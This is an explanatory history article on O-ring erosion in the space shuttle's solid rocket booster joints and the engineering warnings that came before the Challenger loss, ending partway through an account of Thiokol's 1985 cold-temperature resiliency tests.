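# O-ring erosion in the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters and the warnings before the Challenger launch

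## How were the booster joints meant to seal, and what did early tests show?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission led by former Secretary of State William P. Rogers investigated. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published the same year, traced the loss to a single joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster, where hot gas had escaped past two rubber sealing rings. Cameras recorded smoke near the joint less than a second after ignition. A flame appeared there at about 58 seconds and burned into the external fuel tank.

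Two such boosters helped lift every shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a Utah company, designed and built their motors. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the contract, the center's first for a solid-fuel motor. NASA chose Thiokol in November 1973 mainly on price, although its evaluators had ranked the company last of four bidders on design and development. But the selection officials praised the joint because its two rings, with a test port between them, let crews check for leaks without pressurizing the whole motor.

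Thiokol sent each motor to Florida by rail in four steel segments packed with fuel. Crews at the launch site stacked the segments upright, which made three "field joints" per booster. The lowest field joint on the right booster failed on Challenger. A separate nozzle joint connected the motor case to the nozzle and had a different, safer type of backup seal.

NASA numbered its first nine shuttle missions in order, STS-1 to STS-9, and then switched to a code, which NASA's *Behind the Space Shuttle Mission Numbering System* explains. In 41-B, the 4 stands for fiscal year 1984, the 1 for a launch from Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and the B for the second mission planned that year. A mission kept its code even if it was delayed, so the codes don't reliably show launch order. For example, 51-B launched three months after 51-C. Challenger's last mission was 51-L.

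### The joint and its model

The bottom rim of each segment ended in a tongue, the tang, which slid down into a groove, the clevis, on the top rim of the segment below. Pins held the two together. The inner leg of the clevis carried two O-rings, loops of Viton rubber 0.280 inch thick and some 12 feet across, squeezed against the tang. Gas leaking outward would reach the primary O-ring first, with the secondary O-ring behind it as a backup. The only thing between the gas and the rings was a seam in the segments' rubber insulation, which Thiokol packed with asbestos-filled putty.

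Thiokol expected the joint to seal itself at ignition. Rising pressure would push the putty into the seam, compressing the air between the putty and the primary O-ring. The compressed air would then push the ring across its groove and wedge it into the narrow gap between tang and clevis, closing the gap before any flame arrived. If the primary did not seal, gas passing it would push the secondary into the gap in the same way. The whole sequence had to finish in a fraction of a second because the gap widens as the pressure climbs, an effect Thiokol's designers had not foreseen.

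The shuttle joint was based on that of the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built, and its defenders often cited the Titan, but the two designs differed more than they appeared to. In a Titan joint, the insulation of one segment fitted tightly against the insulation of the next. The single O-ring behind it could hold the full gas pressure, but the designers did not intend it to. Thiokol's rings were supposed to take that pressure on every flight, with only putty in front of them. Fitting a second ring also required a longer tang, which bent more easily. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of the Marshall history *Power to Explore*, the shuttle motor was wider than the Titan and ran at a pressure about one-third higher. Its makers glued each O-ring together from up to five lengths of rubber, while Titan's were moulded in one piece, and NASA planned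 to recover the steel cases from the sea and use them up to 20 times.

Thiokol's first design instead paired a bore seal, which sits between two cylindrical surfaces, one inside the other, with a face seal, which sits between two surfaces pressed end to end. The company argued, with good reason, that one error was less likely to spoil both seals because they depended on different manufacturing tolerances and responded differently during assembly.

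The Rogers Commission found two reasons for dropping the face seal. Marshall engineers said it would need tapered pins to keep it properly squeezed, and analysis showed that ignition loads could pop the pins out without specially designed retainers. Two bore seals were also much easier to assemble, which mattered because Thiokol had to put its test motors together horizontally. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, recalled that the company also loosened the gap tolerances slightly to make this possible. It later inserted thin metal shims between the outer walls of the tang and clevis to take up the slack. NASA agreed to the change, but both rings now depended on the width of the same gap, so anything that widened it threatened the primary and backup seals together.

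### Joint rotation and the tests of 1977 and 1978

Motor pressure bends the tang and the inner clevis leg apart, an effect engineers called joint rotation. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would bend toward each other and squeeze the rings tighter. The case wall is half an inch of steel, while the joint, where tang and clevis overlap, is thicker and stiffer. Under pressure the walls above and below the joint swell outward more than the joint does, so the wall slopes where it meets the joint, and the slope twists the ends of both segments. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal expert, described how the tang and inner clevis leg turn in opposite directions, opening the gap at the seals.

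The widening gap affects the secondary O-ring more than the primary. Gas pressure behind the primary keeps forcing it into the gap. The secondary has no pressure behind it as long as the primary holds, so only its own compression keeps it against the metal. If the gap opens further than the rubber springs back, the secondary lifts off the metal and stops sealing.

The first clear sign of trouble came from a "hydroburst" test in September 1977. To test the strength of the steel, engineers filled a case with water and raised the pressure to about 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly one and a half times what a burning motor produces. The steel was strong enough, but instruments at the leak-check port showed the joint opening. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, told the Rogers Commission that the opening at the primary O-ring reached as much as 0.052 inch, nearly a fifth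 of the ring's thickness. Both rings leaked, and when engineers took the joint apart, they found pinches and cuts in each.

Thiokol acknowledged that the seals had failed but reported the test as "a complete success" that had met the design requirements. It had some grounds for this, according to *The Challenger Accident*. The engineers had put the same joint, with the same rings, through 20 cycles of pressure and release, and it leaked only in the last ones. They thought each cycle had pushed the rubber a little further into the gap until it bunched and tore. A flight motor fires only once between assemblies, so they considered a joint that had survived many cycles before leaking to be sound, and they expected careful assembly with shims to deal with the remaining problems.

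Marshall and Thiokol got better measurements in the summer of 1978 from a structural test article, a set of motor cases pressurized with oil. Oil got past the O-rings, but Thiokol again pointed to the repeated pressure cycles, the higher pressures than in flight and the small amount of oil lost. It also doubted the accuracy of the gauges.

Leon Ray, an engineer in Marshall's solid motor branch, drew a different conclusion from a pressure sensor in the space between the two rings. He told the Rogers Commission that the pressure there first fell below atmospheric, because the opening joint enlarged the space faster than the advancing primary ring filled it. At about 700 or 800 psi, the reading suddenly returned to atmospheric. Air could only have entered past the secondary ring, so that ring had come completely off its seat. Ray was speaking from memory, without access to his files, after nearly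 three months in Florida examining wreckage. NASA paperwork later put the loss of the backup seal at about 40 percent of maximum expected pressure, or nearer 400 psi. The secondary ring may have lost its compression well before the space vented, or Ray may have misremembered the number. Either way, the backup seal was lost below the pressure of a normal firing.

Thiokol's reply could not answer that last point. George Hardy, who had managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that the rings had failed outright only in tests far beyond operating pressure. When a commission staff member asked whether unseating the secondary O-ring also took excess pressure, Hardy said it did not, and called this the new information from the 1978 tests.

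In contrast to these results, none of the full motors leaked when fired. Thiokol fired four development motors between July 1977 and February 1979 and three qualification motors by February 1980. Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the motor, testified that engineers took every motor apart and found no erosion (rubber lost to hot gas) on any O-ring. Most managers considered the matter settled after these firings.

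The seven successful test firings should have counted for less than they did. They were decent evidence that a primary ring with well-packed putty would seal, but hardly any evidence that the joint had a backup, because a firing in which the primary ring holds doesn't test the secondary. The test motors also lay on their sides, and after assembling them engineers crawled inside and packed extra putty into the gaps, which nobody could do for a motor stacked for launch.

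### Objections at Marshall

Some Marshall engineers had wanted a different joint from the start. On 2 September 1977 Eudy wrote to the head of Marshall's structures and propulsion laboratory that the first choice should be to correct the design so that the O-rings could never lose contact. In a short study of the options that October, Ray marked "no change" as unacceptable because the tang could move outward and let the seal leak. He recommended a redesigned tang and tighter tolerances on the clevis as the best long-term fix.

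Ray then wrote two memos to Eudy, both signed by his superior John Q. Miller, chief of the solid motor branch. In the first, dated 9 January 1978, they called proper shimming mandatory "to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure" and urged a redesign of the clevis joint on future hardware. In the second, dated 19 January 1979, they drew on the structural tests and called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". They wrote that the gap was so large that the primary ring worked by being forced into it, contrary to normal practice in industry and government, and that the secondary ring could lose contact with the tang completely. They also noted that the contract required seals whose performance could be verified, whereas tests had shown the secondary to be unsatisfactory. The Rogers Commission described this memo as the earliest known official document to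 question the seal's redundancy. Hardy was on its copy list. Thiokol apparently received neither memo, and investigators found no reply from Eudy to Miller.

The following month Ray took the problem to two seal manufacturers, Precision Rubber Products and Parker Seal, and showed them a gap of 0.041 inch. Experts at one of them said that the O-ring "was being asked to perform beyond its intended design" and suggested another type of seal. The Rogers Commission attributes the remark to Precision and *The Challenger Accident* attributes it to Parker, but Ray testified that both firms reacted the same way. He recalled a letter from Parker saying that NASA was in a bad situation and should do all the testing it could.

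Eudy went along on the Precision visit but drew a different conclusion. He told the Rogers Commission that the seal makers had no experience in this range, so Marshall would have to rely on its own test data, which he considered good.

The practical argument at Marshall was about shim sizes. Ray testified that the usual advice was to compress an O-ring by 15 to 25 percent, or 0.042 to 0.070 inch for a 0.280-inch ring. The clearance to be filled varied from 0.030 to 0.065 inch, so he wanted to stock three sizes of shim and use the thickest that would fit in each joint. Thiokol preferred a single standard shim of 0.035 inch because several sizes would complicate its logistics, and Thiokol's view prevailed. Shims increased a ring's initial compression, but Ray had no data suggesting that they reduced the opening caused by joint rotation.

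A new joint would have been expensive. The motor cases were already in production, and Eudy guessed that starting again would have delayed the work by about two years. He denied that this had influenced him and said he had judged the joint satisfactory on engineering grounds, partly because similar joints were flying well on Titan. Joseph Sutter, a member of the Rogers Commission, did not accept the comparison. He said Titan's spent motors come back in pieces, whereas NASA wanted to recover the shuttle's cases and reuse them 19 times.

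Marshall's managers also trusted Thiokol on solid rockets more than they trusted their own staff, whose background was in liquid-fuel engines. William Lucas, the center's director, later said that Marshall had not considered itself expert in Thiokol's work. Miller recalled that someone in his position raised a concern and then did not "push the point". *The Challenger Accident* argues that the investigators of 1986 judged the decision with hindsight and passed over the favourable test results the managers had. That is a fair account of how the decision looked at the time, but a weaker defence of the decision itself, since Ray and Miller had the same results and thought them irrelevant.

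In 1980, NASA asked an outside verification and certification committee to judge whether the shuttle was ready to fly. The committee's propulsion group noticed that the leak check pushed the primary O-ring to the wrong side of its groove, so the ring had to move back across before it could seal. The group was also unsure what the putty did. It asked for full-scale tests of the field joint, including firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit, and for a burst test with one O-ring removed.

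NASA answered that the earlier burst tests and tests then under way on a lighter motor case met the intent of the request, and that larger O-rings and thicker shims gave adequate safety margins. The committee accepted this in September 1980. Hardy thought he remembered a test with one ring missing but was not certain. According to *The Challenger Accident*, NASA did not carry out the recommended test programme before the first flight.

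According to the committee's papers, its members had gathered from a telephone conference that the second O-ring was there mainly to test the first, and that nobody required a backup. But Hardy told the Rogers Commission that this idea was "totally foreign" to him and that redundancy had always been a design requirement.

### From Criticality 1R to Criticality 1

NASA keeps a Critical Items List of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. It rates a part Criticality 1 if the part has no backup and Criticality 1R, for "redundant", if it has one. In November 1980, NASA listed the field joint as 1R.

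The text beneath the label cast doubt on it, stating that NASA could not verify the secondary seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, because joint rotation then left the ring no longer compressed. It was "not known" whether the secondary would seal again if the primary failed after that point. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle programme, read the passage for the Rogers Commission and said he would call it a 1.

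Marshall did not change the joint to Criticality 1 until 17 December 1982, after high-pressure O-ring tests that May and trials of the lightweight case had persuaded its management that Ray was right about rotation. The new entry listed the loss of mission, vehicle and crew as the consequence of a leak.

A Criticality 1 part could fly only if someone justified keeping it. McIntosh had written Thiokol's case on 1 December, citing Titan, the burst and leak tests and the motor firings. Although his task was to defend flight on a single working ring, he also cited a new test of the lightweight case, in which the joint moved only 0.030 inch, as a sign that the secondary ring would stay seated. When an interviewer for the Rogers Commission asked what it would have taken to return the joint to 1R, he said he had thought it already was.

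The new label also meant that the joint broke a NASA rule requiring most shuttle systems to be at least "fail-safe", able to suffer one failure and still end the mission safely. L. Michael Weeks, a senior spaceflight official at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver of the rule on 28 March 1983, a week before the launch of STS-6. Aldrich and a colleague said that NASA approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly, but Weeks denied any connection. He said he signed because of the 1980 committee's review, and added that people in the programme considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". The committee had relied on NASA's assurance that the joint was sufficiently verified.

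From the end of 1982 the official position was that the joint had no dependable backup, but the people running the programme still believed the backup would nearly always work. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, explained their reasoning most clearly. He said the backup would be lost only if two things happened together. The dimensions of the parts had to combine to leave the secondary with too little squeeze, and the primary had to fail after roughly the first 170 milliseconds of ignition, when the joint had already rotated. If the primary failed earlier, gas would reach the secondary while the gap was still small, and the secondary would seal. Hardy agreed, as did Lawrence Mulloy, who had taken over the booster project in November 1982. Glynn Lunney, who had managed the shuttle programme at Johnson Space Center in Houston and handled the waiver there,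 said that removing the R meant only that redundancy did not exist under all circumstances. Rogers told him that this sounded almost contradictory.

The joint's geometry gives the managers' argument some support. Calculations made after the accident for the lowest field joint, the one that failed, put the extra opening at the secondary ring at about 0.017 inch, well under the 0.042 inch of squeeze on a ring compressed by 15 percent. By those figures, only a ring squeezed much less than that would lose contact. But the argument holds only if the rubber springs back as fast as the metal moves, and the Rogers Commission found that the analysis in 1982 and 1983 considered only the shape of the hardware and ignored the effect of temperature on the rings. The argument also depends on how far the joint opened, and Marshall's engineers and Thiokol still had not agreed on the measurements. The "referee"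 test meant to settle the dispute did not finish until after Challenger was lost.

The Critical Items List and the waiver left out the managers' qualification that the backup would be missing only in the worst case. Anyone who relied on those two documents would have concluded that the failure of a single ring could kill the crew. But several documents at both Thiokol and Marshall that tracked O-ring damage still listed the field joint as 1R, meaning it had a backup, long after the change.

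## What O-ring damage was found after flights, and why did flights continue?

Ships recovered the spent boosters from the sea after nearly every shuttle flight, and engineers took the joints apart to inspect the O-rings. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, STS-2, hot gas burned 0.053 inch into the primary O-ring of a field joint, almost a fifth of the ring's thickness. This was the deepest erosion found in any field joint before the Challenger accident.

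According to *The Challenger Accident*, engineers traced the burn to a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil. They thought heat and humidity during assembly had made the putty tacky, and they expected refrigeration to fix this. Marshall told NASA headquarters about the damage but left it out of the Flight Readiness Reviews for the next mission. These reviews were a series of meetings before each launch that started with Thiokol, moved up through several boards at Marshall and ended with the "Level I" review at headquarters. Nobody raised the STS-2 erosion in these reviews until March 1984, after the tenth flight, 41-B, came back with two eroded rings.

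The table lists the main cases, with erosion depths from the Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*. Blow-by is hot gas that passes an O-ring before it has sealed, leaving soot behind the ring.

| Flight | Launch date | Joint | Primary O-ring erosion (inch) | Blow-by past primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | 12 Nov 1981 | Right aft field | 0.053 | No |
| 41-B | 3 Feb 1984 | Left forward field | 0.040 | No |
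| 41-B | | Right nozzle | 0.039 | No |
| 41-D | 30 Aug 1984 | Right forward field | 0.028 | No |
| 41-D | | Left nozzle | 0.046 | Yes |
| 51-C | 24 Jan 1985 | Left forward field | 0.010 | Yes |
| 51-C | | Right center field | 0.038 | Yes |
| 51-C | | Both nozzles | None | Yes |
| 51-B | 29 Apr 1985 | Left nozzle | 0.171 (secondary: 0.032) | Yes |
| 51-B | | Right nozzle | 0.005 | No |
| 61-A | 30 Oct 1985 | Left center and left aft field | None | Yes |
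| 61-A | | Right nozzle | 0.075 | No |
| 61-C | 12 Jan 1986 | Left aft field | 0.004 | No |
| 61-C | | Right nozzle | 0.011 | No |
| 61-C | | Left nozzle | None | Yes |

Five more flights had erosion only in nozzle joints. The deepest was 0.068 inch, on 51-D in April 1985. Of the 15 flights from 41-B to 61-C, only 41-G, 51-A and 51-J came back with no sign of heat on any O-ring in these joints.

### Putty and the leak check

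After stacking a booster, crews tested each joint by pumping nitrogen into the space between its two O-rings, at first to 50 psi, and checking whether the pressure held. But a joint with a bad primary ring could still pass if the putty beyond the ring stopped the leaking nitrogen. This became more likely in the summer of 1983, when NASA switched to putty from Randolph Products after the original manufacturer stopped making its own. The new putty could hold back 50 psi by itself, so engineers raised the test pressure in steps, reaching 200 psi for field joints on 41-B and for nozzle joints on 51-D.

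Nitrogen at 200 psi reliably broke through the putty, so the leak test now checked the O-ring itself, but the nitrogen also left holes in the putty. At ignition, a narrow jet of the motor's gas shot through a hole and burned the O-ring where it struck. Thiokol's tests in 1984 indicated that the worst damage came from a small hole with a large empty space behind it, because the jet kept flowing until it filled the space. When Thiokol ran its small-scale tests without putty, the O-rings were undamaged.

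George Morefield, chief engineer at the contractor United Space Boosters, had already asked whether the joint needed putty. In a March 1984 memo to Mulloy, reproduced in the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, he suggested that if NASA could not give up the tradition of using putty, it might build six or eight gas paths into it so that pressure reached the ring at several points. That July, a Marshall engineer told Thiokol that NASA would not accept a joint without putty.

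Mulloy and Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, both told the Rogers Commission that they had known the leak check could cause erosion. Using it anyway was defensible, because an O-ring that cannot seal is more dangerous than a scorched one that can. But nobody had properly measured the damage the check caused. Marshall asked Thiokol in December 1983 for data on how the test pressure affected the putty, and in March 1985 Marshall staff were still complaining that Thiokol had done nothing.

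The Rogers Commission reported nozzle joint problems on 12 percent of flights at 50 psi, 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi. These figures include flights on which gas heated a ring without eroding it or getting past it. The Commission's flight table gives a different figure for 100 psi, five flights out of eight, or 63 percent, but the rise is steep with either figure.

The Rogers Commission's table shows field-joint erosion or blow-by on 5 of the 15 flights whose field joints were leak-tested at 200 psi (41-B, 41-D, 51-C, 61-A and 61-C), or 6 if 41-C is included, on which gas only heated a ring. The Commission nevertheless wrote that over half of these flights had erosion or blow-by in a field joint, and *The Challenger Accident* repeats this. Before the test pressure was raised to 200 psi, it had happened on one of the eight flights whose boosters were recovered. With so few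 flights, a rise from one in eight to one in three could easily be chance.

The new putty first flew on STS-8, and the nozzle test pressure first went up on STS-9, the next flight, so even the nozzle figures can't show how much of the damage came from the test and how much from the putty. The blow-hole explanation rests more on Thiokol's tests and on the holes engineers found in front of burned rings.

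### The margin after 41-B

The two burned rings on 41-B led to the first serious argument about whether erosion was safe. On 29 February 1984, Keith Coates, an engineer in Marshall's booster office, complained that Thiokol had not shown that an eroded ring could still seal and called its plans for solving the problem "very weak".

On 8 March, Marshall recorded Thiokol's case, which rested on an analysis and a laboratory test. The analysis put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inch. It was reasonable to expect a limit because the jet dies away once gas has filled the space in front of a sealed ring. In the test, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had held 3,000 psi, about three times the pressure in the motor. Mulloy presented this argument at the Level I review in late March, and headquarters agreed to fly 41-C despite the possibility of erosion.

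The flight reviews compared a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inch with 0.095 inch, a difference of 0.005 inch, or about 5.5 percent of the predicted maximum. Mulloy gave the Rogers Commission a larger margin. He said that rings had sealed with 0.125 inch missing and that the worst erosion in a field joint was 0.053 inch, "a factor of two and a half". When Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, replied that the reviews had used 0.090 and 0.095, Mulloy agreed that this left about five and a half percent.

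Keel's figure is probably too harsh in one respect. The ring with 0.095 inch missing did not fail, so the test did not show how much damage a ring could survive. The case for flying STS-6 a year earlier had already cited a test with 0.125 inch cut away. The 0.090 figure was weaker than the 0.095 figure.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, examined Thiokol's erosion model in an appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. The model first calculated the heat where the jet struck the ring, which he thought reasonable. It then assumed that erosion depth grew as the 0.58 power of that heat, an exponent that came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others were half, so erosion of twice the prediction would not have been surprising. If the 0.090-inch estimate carried the same uncertainty, a ring could have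 lost 0.180 inch, well beyond anything in the sealing tests. The strength of the jet was also unpredictable because it depended on the hole in the putty.

Feynman also objected to calling any of this a safety factor. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, he wrote, the design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three. His objection seems to fit how mechanical engineers ordinarily use the term, and it applies equally to Mulloy's factor of two and a half and Keel's five and a half percent.

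In April 1984 Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, ordered a formal review of how the joints sealed. But NASA marked the order "Outside the Flight Readiness Review", so launches did not have to wait for the review. Thiokol sent a plan in May. Mark and James Abrahamson, the head of spaceflight at headquarters, left NASA that spring, and the pressure on Marshall eased. Thiokol and Marshall gave their full answer on 19 August 1985, nine flights after the order.

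### The nozzle joint on 51-B

Thiokol opened the left nozzle joint from 51-B on 25 June 1985, eight weeks after the flight. The primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inch, more than 60 percent of its thickness and nearly twice the supposed maximum erosion. Gas had also eroded the secondary O-ring by 0.032 inch, the first time a secondary had been eroded, but it held.

Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the prediction had failed because the limit of 0.090 inch applied only if the primary ring sealed, and this one never had. Gas flowing past it also had to fill the space between the rings, so it flowed for longer and burned away more rubber. The analysis used to justify flights since 41-B had therefore left out the most important case, a primary ring that failed to seal.

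Thiokol and Marshall concluded that the ring had never been able to seal and that putty had hidden the fault during the leak check. The nozzle joints on 51-B had passed that check at only 100 psi. They reasoned that testing every later nozzle joint at 200 psi would expose such a ring before launch. Their diagnosis did not apply to the field joints, which crews already tested at 200 psi.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy whether the failed analysis of the nozzle joint made the field-joint analysis suspect too. He answered that the higher test pressure guaranteed a primary ring "capable of sealing". But on 51-C, five months before the diagnosis, gas had blown past the primary rings of two field joints tested at 200 psi. Gas blew past primary rings again in two field joints on 61-A, and in nozzle joints tested at 200 psi on 51-G, 61-B and 61-C. No secondary ring eroded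 again before Challenger, which supports the diagnosis. The higher pressure may well have exposed rings that could not seal at all, but it could not show that a ring would seal quickly enough at ignition, when the joint was opening.

The explanation also came quickly. Mulloy raised the damage at Marshall on 27 June, and Thiokol presented a longer analysis on 1 July. On 2 July Mulloy told Level I that the problem was "closed" and gave a first argument for accepting erosion of a secondary ring. The Rogers Commission found nothing in that briefing about how far the 0.171 inch of erosion exceeded the predicted maximum, which Thiokol had by then lowered to 0.070 inch.

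A computer model called ORING also reassured Thiokol. According to the model, it was "improbable" that gas would burn through a sealed primary O-ring, or through the secondary after passing the primary. *The Challenger Accident* points out that the model used data from flights and tests in which no joint had failed catastrophically, so it was bound to produce no proof of a hazard. Thiokol also described the primary O-ring damage on 51-B as "within historical levels", which is hard to understand because the previous record was 0.068 inch.

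### The launch constraint and its waivers

Marshall considered 51-B serious enough that in July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint, covering 51-F and every later flight. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, an open problem with a critical part blocked launches until engineers resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, from 51-F to 61-C. Challenger's last flight had no recorded waiver because Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint required him to present the latest damage at the flight review and show that it was within past experience. This was a looser test than the one in the 1980 letter. The 200-psi leak check gave him a reason to expect no more primary rings that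 could never seal, but he had no such reason to expect erosion to stop, and nozzle rings kept eroding.

NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme office in Houston, known as Level II. Officials there and at headquarters apparently never learned of this one, and the Rogers Commission found no mention of it in any flight review briefing. Mulloy put no constraint on the field joint, although NASA had rated it Criticality 1 since 1982, meaning it had no dependable backup.

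In reviews, officials described the erosion in mild terms. Marshall first called it "acceptable" in March 1984, based on two figures from Thiokol. In September 1984, after 41-D, Mulloy described the possible erosion as less than the "allowable" erosion, although no specification for the joint set an allowable amount. By September 1985, the damage on 51-I, which was 0.064 inch deep, was reported in a single line as "within experience base".

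The phrase "within experience base" changed the standard. Damage had been "acceptable" if it was less than a tested ring could survive. Now it had to be no worse than damage on earlier flights, and 51-B had just raised that maximum to 0.171 inch. The 0.075 inch on 61-A was classed as "previously accepted experience" although it exceeded the 0.070-inch prediction. In December 1985 Level I heard that 61-B had no anomalies, although both its nozzle joints had eroded. At the Level I review for Challenger on 15 January 1986, three days after 61-C took off, Mulloy reported no anomalies on that flight either.

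### Explanations of why NASA accepted the damage

The Rogers Commission said that NASA and Morton Thiokol accepted growing risks, apparently because they had "got away with it" on earlier flights. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

*The Challenger Accident* defends the engineers' sincerity but concedes that their certainty rested on weak analysis. They had laboratory tests, small-scale firings and a string of successful flights, and when an eroded ring held, they took that as a sign that the joint worked even when damaged. Mulloy called the issue "an O-ring erosion problem not a joint leak problem" and said that nobody had ever recommended stopping flights until the erosion was gone.

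The best-known account comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), the enlarged edition of a 1996 book, she argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake and that nobody at NASA was guilty of misconduct. She told John Davies for *Risk in the rules* (1996) that the case first attracted her because managers had apparently broken safety rules, but she then found that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules. She calls what happened the "normalization of deviance", in which people inside an organisation come to regard as normal something that outsiders would see as plainly wrong.

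Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why flights continued even though people were looking for danger. Some warnings were mixed because flights without O-ring damage could follow one with damage, as 41-G and 51-A followed 41-D. Others were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually, damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Budget and schedule pressures discouraged a thorough study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate, but NASA did stop flying for dangers it considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Senior officials relied on the project's own engineers for information, so each review tended to confirm the previous one.

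Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes her reply to Feynman: "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". She is right if the phrase means knowingly taking a gamble. But Feynman himself wrote that officials had "fooled themselves" into believing they understood the erosion. He objected that a safe flight is little evidence that the next one will be safe when nobody understands the cause of the damage, and this is true even if the engineers were sincere.

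Vaughan's argument about the rules is less well supported. The waivers fit it reasonably well, since a waiver was an ordinary NASA procedure. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she also recalls finding that a commission member had not understood the language a NASA manager was using. Marshall's failure to report the constraint to Level II is harder to reconcile with her argument. *The Challenger Accident* notes that NASA had relaxed its reporting requirements in 1983, but Criticality 1 problems still had to be reported to Houston, and Mulloy admitted that he had not told the managers there directly.

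51-B is also the hardest flight to explain by saying that engineers gradually came to accept O-ring damage, because the people who found the damage saw it as serious and unusual. Mulloy called the erosion of the secondary ring a "new and significant event" that "we certainly did not understand", and he imposed the launch constraint because of it. In an April 1988 interview quoted in *The Challenger Accident*, he said that if engineers had made a "fatal error", it was accepting a destroyed primary ring and a damaged secondary ring as something "to fly with".

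He said this after the accident, and he had an interest in spreading the blame across "a lot of people in engineering". His remark is still evidence against the idea that the decision was reasonable given what was known in 1985, because he was criticising a judgment about damage he had fully known about at the time. It doesn't show that he had thought the joint unsafe. Vaughan's account explains well why he and his colleagues were so ready to believe a reassuring diagnosis after four years of rings that had burned but still sealed. But the Commission was right that they should have rejected it, because the field joints on 51-C had already passed the same test that was supposed to make the nozzle joints safe.

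## What did the engineers know about cold weather?

Thiokol had not treated the weather as a cause of O-ring damage before 51-C, which took off on 24 January 1985. In the days before the launch, the temperature in Florida had fallen to between 18 and 22°F. By liftoff the air had warmed to about 64°F, but the joints warmed more slowly. Thiokol later calculated that the O-rings had still been at 53°F, colder than on any earlier shuttle flight.

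The erosion on 51-C, in two field joints, was shallower than on STS-2, but hot gas had also got past the primary ring in both joints. The Rogers Commission called it the worst blow-by on any flight up to then. In the right center joint, the gas had blackened the grease behind the primary ring along 110 degrees of the joint's circumference, or about 12 feet. It had also heated 29.5 inches of the secondary ring without eroding it, the first time heat had visibly affected a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, who inspected the hardware, told the Commission that the grease was "absolutely jet black" and that chemical analysis had found the remains of putty and O-ring in it.

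Boisjoly worried more about gas passing a ring before it sealed than about deeper burns on rings that had sealed, because gas flowing around the edge of an unsealed ring removes rubber much faster. He described a race between the ring moving into the gap and the gas destroying it. If the primary ring was destroyed before it sealed, only the secondary ring would be left to hold the gas, and on 51-C the heat had already reached the secondary ring.

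### The warning in the February reviews

On 31 January Mulloy sent an urgent message ordering a review of every case of erosion or gas flow past a primary ring (blow-by) before the next mission, then called 51-E. He also asked what would limit the flow past the rings on 51-C. Thiokol first described the damage that day and gave its most detailed analysis so far on 8 February. Thiokol concluded that low temperature had "enhanced" the probability of blow-by, that 51-C had experienced the "worst case temperature change in Florida history", and that the same could happen on the next flight. It still judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable".

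On 12 February, Mulloy and Thiokol gave a slightly shorter briefing to Marshall's shuttle projects office, which still included the sentence about cold. Two days later, Mulloy did not discuss the damage in detail at the review for the whole center. At Level I on 21 February, he showed two charts on the damage, with no mention of temperature on either. The charts' rationale for flying was "limited exposure time and redundancy", although NASA had officially stopped counting the joint as redundant two years earlier.

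In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly claims that he told the reviews cold had caused the blow-by, and that NASA's programme managers insisted on softening this for the higher boards. The surviving charts partly support him. The version he reproduces as the final one reads only "Condition is acceptable", without the words "not desirable". But it keeps the sentence about low temperature, so any softening at that stage was slight. The warning about cold disappeared later, when Mulloy shortened the briefing for more senior officials. He also shortened the rest of the O-ring material, so the charts don't show whether he meant to suppress the warning.

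Thiokol also made the warning easy to dismiss by describing the temperature change for 51-C as the worst in Florida's history. Anyone who believed this had little reason to expect another like it the following winter.

### The resiliency test

Back in Utah, Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson discussed whether cold rubber might spring back too slowly to follow the joint as it opened. At Thompson's request, Thiokol tested the rubber's ability to spring back, called resiliency, in March 1985.

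The engineers laid an O-ring in a full-size groove cut in a flat plate and pressed a second plate down on it, squeezing the ring by 0.040 inch. After bringing the assembly to the chosen temperature, they moved the plates apart by 0.030 inch. A ring that sprang back fully would have stayed in contact with both plates, with 0.010 inch of squeeze left.

In Thiokol's tests, the ring never lost contact with the plate at 100°F. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A real joint opens during the first 0.6 second or so after ignition, so a ring that takes 2.4 seconds to regain contact would be too late to seal it, and the ring at 50°F would provide no backup. Thiokol also tested a thicker ring, 0.295 inch instead of 0.280. At 50°F, it lost contact for two to three seconds, about as long as the standard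 ring did at 75°F, so the company considered thicker rings as a quick improvement.

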